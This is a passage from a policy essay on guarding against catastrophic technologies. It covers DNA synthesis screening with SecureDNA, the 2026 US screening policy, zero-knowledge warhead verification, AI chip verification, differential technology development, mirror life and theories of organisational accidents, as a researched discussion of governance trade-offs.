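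An ordinary hash wouldn't be enough. The pieces are so short that somebody could hash every possible one and look up the answers. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, which neither the company nor the database knows. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) gives the formula as

f(s) = M(s)ᵏ

where s is the piece of DNA, M(s) is its ordinary hash and k is the key. The company has to get this result from a separate key server without revealing M(s). A toy example shows how. Say M(s) is 2 and k is 5.

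1. The company picks a random number, say 3, and sends the key server 2³ = 8.
2. The key server raises this to the power of its key and returns 8⁵ = 32,768.
3. The company takes the cube root, which is 32. This equals 2⁵, the answer it needed.

The key server never received the 2, and the company never received the 5. With ordinary numbers, either could calculate the other's secret, so the real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which working backwards is infeasible.

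The company then sends the keyed hash to the database, which returns a result of accepted, needs attention or denied. The database also returns a signed and dated receipt so the company can later prove it screened the order.

Anyone who stole the key could decode both the orders and the list, so the designers split the key among several servers. With five servers, for example, any three might be able to do the calculation together, while the shares held by two would reveal nothing about the key. The shares change regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers between one change and the next. The servers also limit how many pieces anyone can test, which stops people from reconstructing the list by trying every sequence. The system hides orders from the screening service and eavesdroppers, but the company that makes the DNA still sees the whole order.

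Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of real orders from the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41 percent of the genes. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, and the system flagged none of the DNA ordered for storing data. The researchers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first denial, few enough for people to investigate each one. An authorised laboratory can avoid a denial by attaching a digital permit from its biosafety officer.

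These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the system, and they are better evidence about false alarms than about missed threats. Matching sequences is also not enough to identify plotters, because most people who order a dangerous gene are legitimate scientists. And the software can't screen orders placed with manufacturers that choose not to use it.

Screening also has to be kept up to date. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software that suppliers used. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the tests were done only on computers and didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study was published. Baum and colleagues expect lists of known hazards and their variants to protect against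 less and less as AI gets better at designing proteins unlike anything in nature.

### Where the screening rules stand in late 2026

DNA screening has been mainly voluntary for years. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that wants binding rules, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

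On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, which replaces a weaker framework from 2024 and will take full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a briefing by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life science will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. New benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that the software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

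The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future president could also revise it, and NIST may not get enough money to carry it out. 王 (2026) reports several biosecurity experts' reactions in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who helped design SecureDNA, also welcomed the policy but found some of its wording too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins.

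Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis providers. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would direct the Commerce Department to make them screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and neither had become law by mid-November. The idea has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* was signed by people ranging from the heads of the major AI laboratories to critics of AI.

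American rules can't cover the whole market, though. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep selling to American customers. It also describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand.

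*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80 percent of providers would screen orders, and 90 percent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants plotters to be unable to tell which providers might let an order through. If 80 percent of providers screen and 90 percent of those do it well, a plotter who picks a provider at random has a 72 percent chance of facing effective screening, but one who knows which providers don't screen can avoid it entirely. However, the same secrecy makes it harder for the public to find out which companies are careless.

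The new American rules also protect privacy less than the technology would allow. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Investigators would need some record to trace an attack, but Baum and colleagues suggest storing only the keyed hashes and dividing the old keys among trusted parties, who could release them after a catastrophe.

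### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem. Under past treaties, the United States and Russia mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. If a treaty required them to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that each warhead was real without learning how to build one.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) and developed it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets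 of a pair. Bob checks nine pairs, which makes him confident that the tenth also matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the bags held 40 marbles each and the buckets already held 317 each, Bob counts 357 in both. He knows the bags match but can't tell that they held 40.

The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. Inspectors shine a neutron beam through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. An ordinary count would reveal the design, so the host country secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern. It preloads 500 where 700 neutrons should get through, and 900 where 300 should. A genuine warhead then gives about 1,200 everywhere, the same count the detectors would show with nothing in the beam. If a fake lets 800 neutrons through where 700 should pass, the total there is 1,300. Random noise is only about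 √1,200 ≈ 35, so the difference of 100 is noticeable.

A dishonest host could preload a detector to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the warhead being inspected and which to use on a genuine reference warhead. A cheating host has a 1 in 2 chance of going undetected in one round and a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

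In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version of the system. They used aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead, and detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to hack. When the object matched the reference, the bubble counts varied randomly around the expected total and revealed nothing about the pattern of cubes. The system clearly detected three of the four altered patterns. The result was less certain for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because noise alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3 percent of the time.

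The experiment supports the basic idea, but it used only one beam energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material. The method also needs a reference warhead that the inspectors trust, perhaps one they pick from a deployed missile. It keeps the warhead's design fully secret only if the host follows the rules. A host that cheats may expose part of the design, which Philippe and colleagues see as a useful deterrent.

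In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, other physicists instead compared objects by the neutron energies that their materials absorb, with an extra filter in the beam to hide the details. Inspectors could learn only upper limits on what the object contained. But according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, published in 2023, nobody had fully worked out an optimal protocol. None of these methods would find a warhead that a country had hidden.

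### Could inspectors check AI chips?

Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A treaty could therefore use controls on these chips to enforce rules on AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. But the chips also process company secrets, private conversations and military data, so inspectors can't simply look at everything the chips compute.

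Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that each chip occasionally record a hash of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask for the training records that explain those chips' hashes, then check parts of the records by repeating the calculations on a computer both sides trust. They wouldn't need to check many chips. If an illegal training run used 1 percent of the chips in a data centre, the chance of missing it in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

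Later proposals are designed not to depend on one device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring equipment, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes putting a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. The processor could check that a task obeyed agreed rules and confirm this to outsiders without disclosing the data.

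Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attackers. The owner has the chips in its own building and may have a state's resources to break into them. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. Millions of chips already in use lack the proposed features. Repeating a calculation on a different machine may also give slightly different results, which leaves room to hide small changes.

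Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Even perfect monitors in every declared data centre would miss a secret one, and better training methods might let developers do more with fewer chips. A country would also have good reason to refuse the monitors if a foreign government could use them to spy or to switch chips off.

### What would have to be proved, and to whom?

Nielsen has suggested aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. He uses "provable" to mean very strongly guaranteed. Some guarantees would be mathematical, but a theorem can't cover everything in the real world, so the rest would have to be practical safeguards.

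He is hopeful because past surveillance systems had so much room for improvement. Most had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition. He is also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens.

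But as he acknowledges, Apple can't arrest him. It also operates under laws that a would-be dictator might change. Past regimes often lacked oversight because their leaders didn't want it. The simple improvements may be easy to design but hard to get a government to accept.

Different people would also need different proof. The public would need to know that the system would catch an attack. Successful attacks are too rare to show whether it works, so independent testers would have to try to get past it, as NIST will do with DNA screening. The people it monitored would need to know that it looked only for what they had agreed to. Other countries would need to know that whoever ran it couldn't use it to spy on them.

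The second of these proofs is especially difficult when the list of targets is secret. SecureDNA's designers have published most of its code, but they want the system to be able to screen for hazards without anyone being able to read them from the list. This is tolerable for DNA, because a scientist whose harmless order is refused will notice and complain. The same method could search private messages for forbidden phrases and report the senders without their knowledge. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to match photos on people's phones against hashes of known child abuse images. Critics replied that governments could demand that other images be added to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

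Cryptography can prove that a system looked only for what was on its list, but somebody still has to decide what goes on that list. Trask and colleagues make the same point when they call their tools "morally agnostic". They give the example of a company that analyses people's online activity without seeing any individual's data, then uses the results to manipulate those people.

### Threats without a chokepoint

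Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of metal and glass has no chokepoint. Real dangers can also bypass a chokepoint or stop depending on one. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. Training a powerful AI model takes a large data centre, but running a copy takes far less equipment. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall every copy. Many cyberattacks need only a computer and an internet connection.

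Some dangerous people are also allowed through the chokepoint. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to the Hindustan Times article. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army biodefence laboratory, so a screening system would have approved his orders.

To prevent attacks like these, a government would have to watch people more closely, and if anyone could carry out the attack, this would again produce 1,000 innocent suspects for every plotter. The government could instead do more to limit the damage. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic came from a laboratory or from nature.

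## Can society speed up protective technology and slow dangerous technology?

Vaccines and clean indoor air protect people whether or not the police have found the attacker, so having them early would reduce the need for surveillance. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

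He favoured this partly because he doubted that bans would work. Somebody will probably develop any feasible and profitable technology, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban is on a weapon that copies itself. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also thinks public opposition has plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

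In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues published a fuller version of the principle, under the name differential technology development. They contrast technologies that increase risk with three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology makes another technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal. Sandbrink and colleagues recommend changing the relative timing of technologies so that risk-reducing ones arrive in time to be useful.

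### Why the order matters

Bostrom argued in 2019 that the order in which technologies arrive would matter even if every possible technology were certain to be invented. Speeding up all invention, as Tabarrok suggested, would shorten the dangerous gap between a technology and the defence against it, but changing their relative timing could close it. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and the defence in 20. If all invention went twice as fast, they would arrive in years 5 and 10, still leaving five dangerous years. If people instead delayed the dangerous technology by five years and brought the defence forward by five, both would arrive in year 15.

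Faster science might still favour defenders. In a simple model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations have the newest technology, while small groups that might attack them have only what existed T years ago. If technology improves at a rate of g per year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

(s / o) × (1 + g)ᵀ

where s and o measure how often science produces safe and offensive capabilities. With a lag of 20 years, raising g from 3 to 6 percent raises the multiplier (1 + g)ᵀ from 1.8 to 3.2. AI could weaken this effect by giving small groups access to newer technology. If they could use half of the capabilities they now lack, the multiplier would rise only from 1.3 to 1.5, and it could never exceed 2, however fast science went.

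The model also assumes that large organisations can use a new defence immediately. If it takes them D years to put one into use, the exponent becomes T − D. When D is 25 and T is 20, faster science helps the attackers.

### Why markets supply too little safety

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks what determines a society's "supply of safety". He finds that markets supply it well when a danger is immediate and visible to customers. In the 1950s several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, broke up in flight. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50.

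Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see, or borne by other people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer, and it took decades for anyone to understand this. Even then, a customer who paid extra for a refrigerator without CFCs would have received only a tiny share of the benefit.

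Fire protection has the same problem. Suppose a fire-resistant wall costs a homeowner $1,000 and prevents $600 of expected damage to her house and $900 to her neighbours' houses. She would lose money by building it, although it prevents more damage than it costs. If a building code requires everyone on the street to have one, each household pays $1,000 and avoids $1,500 of damage on average. Safety of this kind is partly a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little of it.

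Nielsen's figure of more than $300 billion a year for American fire safety includes the damage that fires did. It comes from *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017), which put the total cost at $328.5 billion in 2014, or 1.9 percent of GDP. Of this, $273.1 billion was spending on protection and $55.4 billion was losses. Americans therefore spent about $860 each on protection, nearly five times what they lost. These figures show that a rich country can sustain very expensive protection for decades with little loss of liberty, but not whether Americans spent the right amount, because nobody knows how much would have burned without that protection.

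Something similar might work against disease. Nielsen, crediting Carl Shulman, says that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of what San Francisco property does, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. So if biological disasters became common enough, a rich society could probably afford to make its ordinary buildings much harder for a virus to spread in.

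### Paying for protection

**Public research funding** pays scientists before anyone knows whether their work will succeed, so it suits basic problems with no obvious customer. For example, publicly funded work on earlier coronaviruses gave vaccine makers a head start when Covid-19 appeared. But the funder bears the risk of failure and has to guess which projects are promising.

**Prizes** pay only for success, so the funder doesn't have to choose a method in advance. In 2014 a British prize fund offered £8 million for a quick test that would help doctors avoid prescribing the wrong antibiotics. It took ten years to find a winner, a test for urinary infections. Competitors have to pay for their own research until they win, which favours those with money. A prize also doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy the invention.

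**Advance purchase commitments** address this last problem by promising to buy the product. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply. In return, they agreed to sell the rest to poorer countries for no more than $3.50. In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

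Some of those children would have received the vaccine anyway. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and better versions were in late development when the commitment began, so the programme is better evidence that a purchase commitment can get factories built than that it can produce an invention. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had overpaid Pfizer and GSK. It would also be hard to write a contract for a vaccine against a virus nobody has made yet. A government could instead commit to buying reusable masks, or pay companies to keep spare vaccine factories ready.

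**Building standards** can require safety equipment by law, so a manufacturer who develops a better alarm or air filter knows there will be demand for it. They also stop builders from undercutting competitors by skimping on safety. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for reducing the spread of airborne infections in buildings. It is voluntary unless a government or a client requires it. Industries often resist compulsory standards, as many car companies resisted seatbelt laws. Standards can also slow innovation if they specify a particular device instead of a result, such as how much clean air each person must get.

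**A Pigouvian tax** would discourage risky technologies by charging their developers for the expected harm to others. If a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the tax should be $100 million. But if experts can only narrow the chance to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the right tax could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion.

Even a measurable harm is hard to price. Nielsen notes that the US government valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. A tax on AI would be harder still to design, because a system that looks safe may have dangerous abilities nobody has found, and the many harmless users would pay for the harm done by a few. He suggests starting with narrow versions, such as a tax on security vulnerabilities. Liability law can create a similar incentive by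 making companies pay for harm after it happens, although no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

### Protection without a central controller

None of these instruments determines who will control the protective technology. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it could help governments enforce necessary rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, since governments can use it for tyranny.

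Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme called d/acc in November 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include air filtration, germicidal light, open-source vaccines, secure software, and tools that let the public add corrections to misleading posts. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) describes d/acc as combining ideas that people often think are in tension, such as slowing down and going faster.

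Buterin thinks people can live more freely where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. A family with an air filter and good masks is harder to infect and doesn't have to trust officials to use surveillance cameras properly. If a dictator later takes power, the filter gives him no new way to control them. For someone who counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, this is a major advantage over the High-tech Panopticon.

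Decentralised tools have limits too. Encryption protects plotters as well as everyone else, and an air filter in one flat does little for the neighbours. Many of these tools are also public goods, so somebody has to pay for them. Nielsen finds that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make the market reward protective technology.

Buterin's January 2025 update shows how hard it is to avoid central control. He suggested relying first on liability and, if that was not enough, on a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an AI emergency. Large AI computers would need weekly approval to keep running from three international bodies, which could approve only all the machines or none. This would make it difficult to favour one country or company, but the bodies would still control a central switch, and people would have to trust them not to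 use it for political ends.

### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

Technology that seems protective may also increase danger. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield could make a nuclear first strike more tempting, because the United States would have less reason to fear retaliation. Nielsen finds similar disputes about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It might limit global warming but might also disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it only to his own side before releasing a virus.

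Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen suspects few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, although he thinks it at least plausible that such systems will be essential for developing defences. He wonders whether people classify technologies by the danger they hear about most.

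Research on making AI systems obey their users is especially hard to classify as protective or dangerous. It could help prevent an AI from escaping human control, but Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much of it also increases the danger by making AI easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of systems that could help people invent new weapons. His main example is training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which helped make ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product. He recommends asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

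People who think the main danger is an AI that nobody can control will find this test too simple. A company might need to get better at controlling its systems even if that also makes them more profitable. The disagreement is largely about which catastrophe is more likely and how much research on control speeds up AI development, and there is little evidence about either.

These disputes make differential technology development a poor basis for permanently classifying every technology as protective or dangerous. Some technologies, such as fire-resistant materials, are still clearly protective. For unclear cases, Nielsen recommends getting independent assessments from people with different views and repeating them as circumstances change.

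### Knowledge that helps both sides

Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of the world is dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also helped make nuclear weapons possible. People probably could not have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the bomb. Similarly, learning how to help a gene therapy avoid the immune system also reveals how a virus might do so.

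Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an AI model may not work for long. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a model called Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model was then very bad at generating human viruses. But Arc released the model and its training code openly, and Arc's researchers acknowledged that further training might get around the precaution. Some gene therapies use modified human viruses, so companies have a commercial reason to do that training.

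Defensive research can create hazards. Kevin Esvelt has criticised a government agency's project to find animal viruses that could cause pandemics, publish their genomes and rank them by threat. The list could help vaccine developers prepare, but it could also help a terrorist choose a weapon.

Still, most funding decisions concern particular projects rather than scientific understanding as a whole. The physics of ultraviolet light is dual-use in principle, but a lamp that kills germs in a classroom does little to help someone make a virus. A funder can favour the lamp over the ranked list of viruses without deciding whether science is good on balance. Differential development is therefore easier for finished products than for basic research.

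### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, that makes technology hard to steer even when everyone has good intentions. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

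Asbestos shows how expensive a late change can be. Builders used it for decades because it resists fire, and a fire safety planner in 1930 might reasonably have recommended more of it. Many countries are still removing it from old buildings.

Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions easy to correct instead of trying to predict everything. A government could approve a new material for a limited time, for example, or avoid depending on a single supplier. Sandbrink and colleagues add that changing the timing of technologies can help even when a harmful one is already widespread. Coal was in wide use when governments began subsidising solar power, but the subsidies helped make solar panels so cheap that many countries now build them instead of new coal plants.

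Neither answer works if the first mistake is fatal. People have to survive a bad policy to correct it, and a substitute for a self-spreading weapon would come too late if somebody had already released the weapon. For such technologies, people have to act on theory before they have seen any harm, and accept that they will sometimes give up a useful technology that would have been safe.

### What if attack wins in the end?

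Advancing defence makes the most sense if defence can eventually win. The balance between offence and defence may change as both sides get better. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding each one. On average, attackers will find 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that defenders miss. This number rises from 9 when p is 10 percent to 25 when p is 50 percent, then falls to about 1 when p is 99 percent. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found this pattern in their 2019 models of cyberattacks and land invasions, where more investment favoured attackers at first and defenders later.

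Defenders win in this example because the program has a limited number of flaws and they can fix any they find. But nobody has a complete list of possible pathogens, and a vaccine against one may not work against another. Defences that work regardless of the pathogen, such as clean air and masks, avoid part of this problem.

Some attacks might have no defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin" and gives the extreme example of a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He thinks this is implausible, but if it were possible, the only protection would be to avoid the science that led to it. The more likely such technologies are, the more a society needs to rely on restraint rather than on speeding up defence.

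### Mirror life

Mirror life is a rare case in which scientists have tried to stop a dangerous technology before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. None exists, but some researchers were working on parts of one out of curiosity.

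Thirty-eight scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* on 12 December 2024, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. Many of the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. If mirror bacteria could spread in nature, they might kill a large share of the world's people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove them.

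The scientists thought creating mirror life would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Nielsen notes that many of those who signed had worked on elements of mirror life and publicly gave that work up.

Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so the warning relies on experiments with mirror-image molecules and on reasoning about ecology. A mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong form. But according to the technical report, some nutrients have no mirror image, and bacteria can live on them. Mirror bacteria might still fail to spread, but the potential loss is so large and irreversible that even a modest probability of it is a good reason to wait.

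Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. They held further conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and at the University of Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror life. Neither the meetings nor the committee could bind anyone, so restraint has depended largely on researchers and funders keeping their word.

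Restraint requires giving up unusually little here. Few laboratories have the skills to make whole mirror organisms, no industry depends on them, and most of the expected benefits are available from mirror-image molecules alone. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether scientists and companies would give up a technology that was already making money, which was the kind Bostrom thought nobody could stop.

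The main dispute is about how much of the research leading up to a mirror cell to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image proteins, has argued against stopping work on mirror-image molecules because of a distant danger from whole mirror-image organisms. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" also supports continuing useful work on mirror-image drugs. But some tools that would make those drugs cheaper could also make a mirror cell easier to build. If funders restrict the tools now, patients may lose treatments because of a danger that might never arise. If they wait until a mirror cell is close, more laboratories will have the tools and more companies will have a reason to oppose restrictions.

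## What makes safety rules hold inside companies, laboratories and agencies?

The restraint on mirror life works only while researchers and funders keep their word. Other safety rules likewise work only if people in a company, laboratory or army unit follow them on ordinary days, when nothing seems wrong and skipping a step would save time or money. Since the 1980s, social scientists have disagreed about whether any organisation can follow such rules reliably enough to run a very dangerous technology safely.

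### Are some accidents inevitable?

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, so they reduced the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Each failure was small, but nobody had foreseen how they would combine.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this accident. In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, he argues that two properties make a major accident likely in the long run, whatever precautions people take. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, where a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely brings down the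 others. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often.

Perrow also argues that extra safeguards can cause new kinds of accident because they add complexity. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Suppose a cooling pump fails 1 time in 100. Adding a second pump should reduce the chance that both fail to 1 in 10,000. But if the switch that connects them has a fault that disables both 1 time in 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 900. The backup is still worth having, but cooling fails 11 times as often as the engineers expect.

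Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, a young crew with high turnover launches and lands jets on a short deck crowded with fuel and bombs. The researchers credited overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of letting whoever is closest to a problem decide. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who describes the researchers' central belief as being that a well-designed organisation can be much more rational than the people in it.

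Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason for doubt is that the organisations studied often have time to spare, which operators of a tightly coupled system don't have. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and can hold them on the ground in a storm, and an aircraft carrier can usually stop flight operations if something looks wrong.

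### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons accidents. High-reliability theory predicted that the military would have very few serious failures and learn from each one, because it had discipline, money, many backups and an overwhelming reason to be careful. Perrow's theory predicted that the archives would show a series of near-disasters, some of them caused by the safeguards.

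Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed a war had started, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

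In another case, the safeguard itself created a hazard. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had broken down. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar and there had been a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would in a Soviet attack.

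Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory more strongly. He also found that the military learned less than it should have, because people who reported mistakes risked their careers and commanders wanted to protect their organisation's reputation.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence for the high-reliability view. Even if the chance of one had been 1 percent a year, there would have been a 62 percent chance of getting from 1945 to 1993 without one. The near misses are more informative. Defenders of the view can point out that somebody did stop the planes at Volk Field, but the near misses also show which safeguards failed and how few were left. They suggest that it may be better to loosen the coupling than to add another backup. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, for example, would give officers more time to discover that an alarm was false.

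### How aviation learns from near misses

Perrow classed aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airlines have become very safe, partly by making it easy to learn about mistakes.

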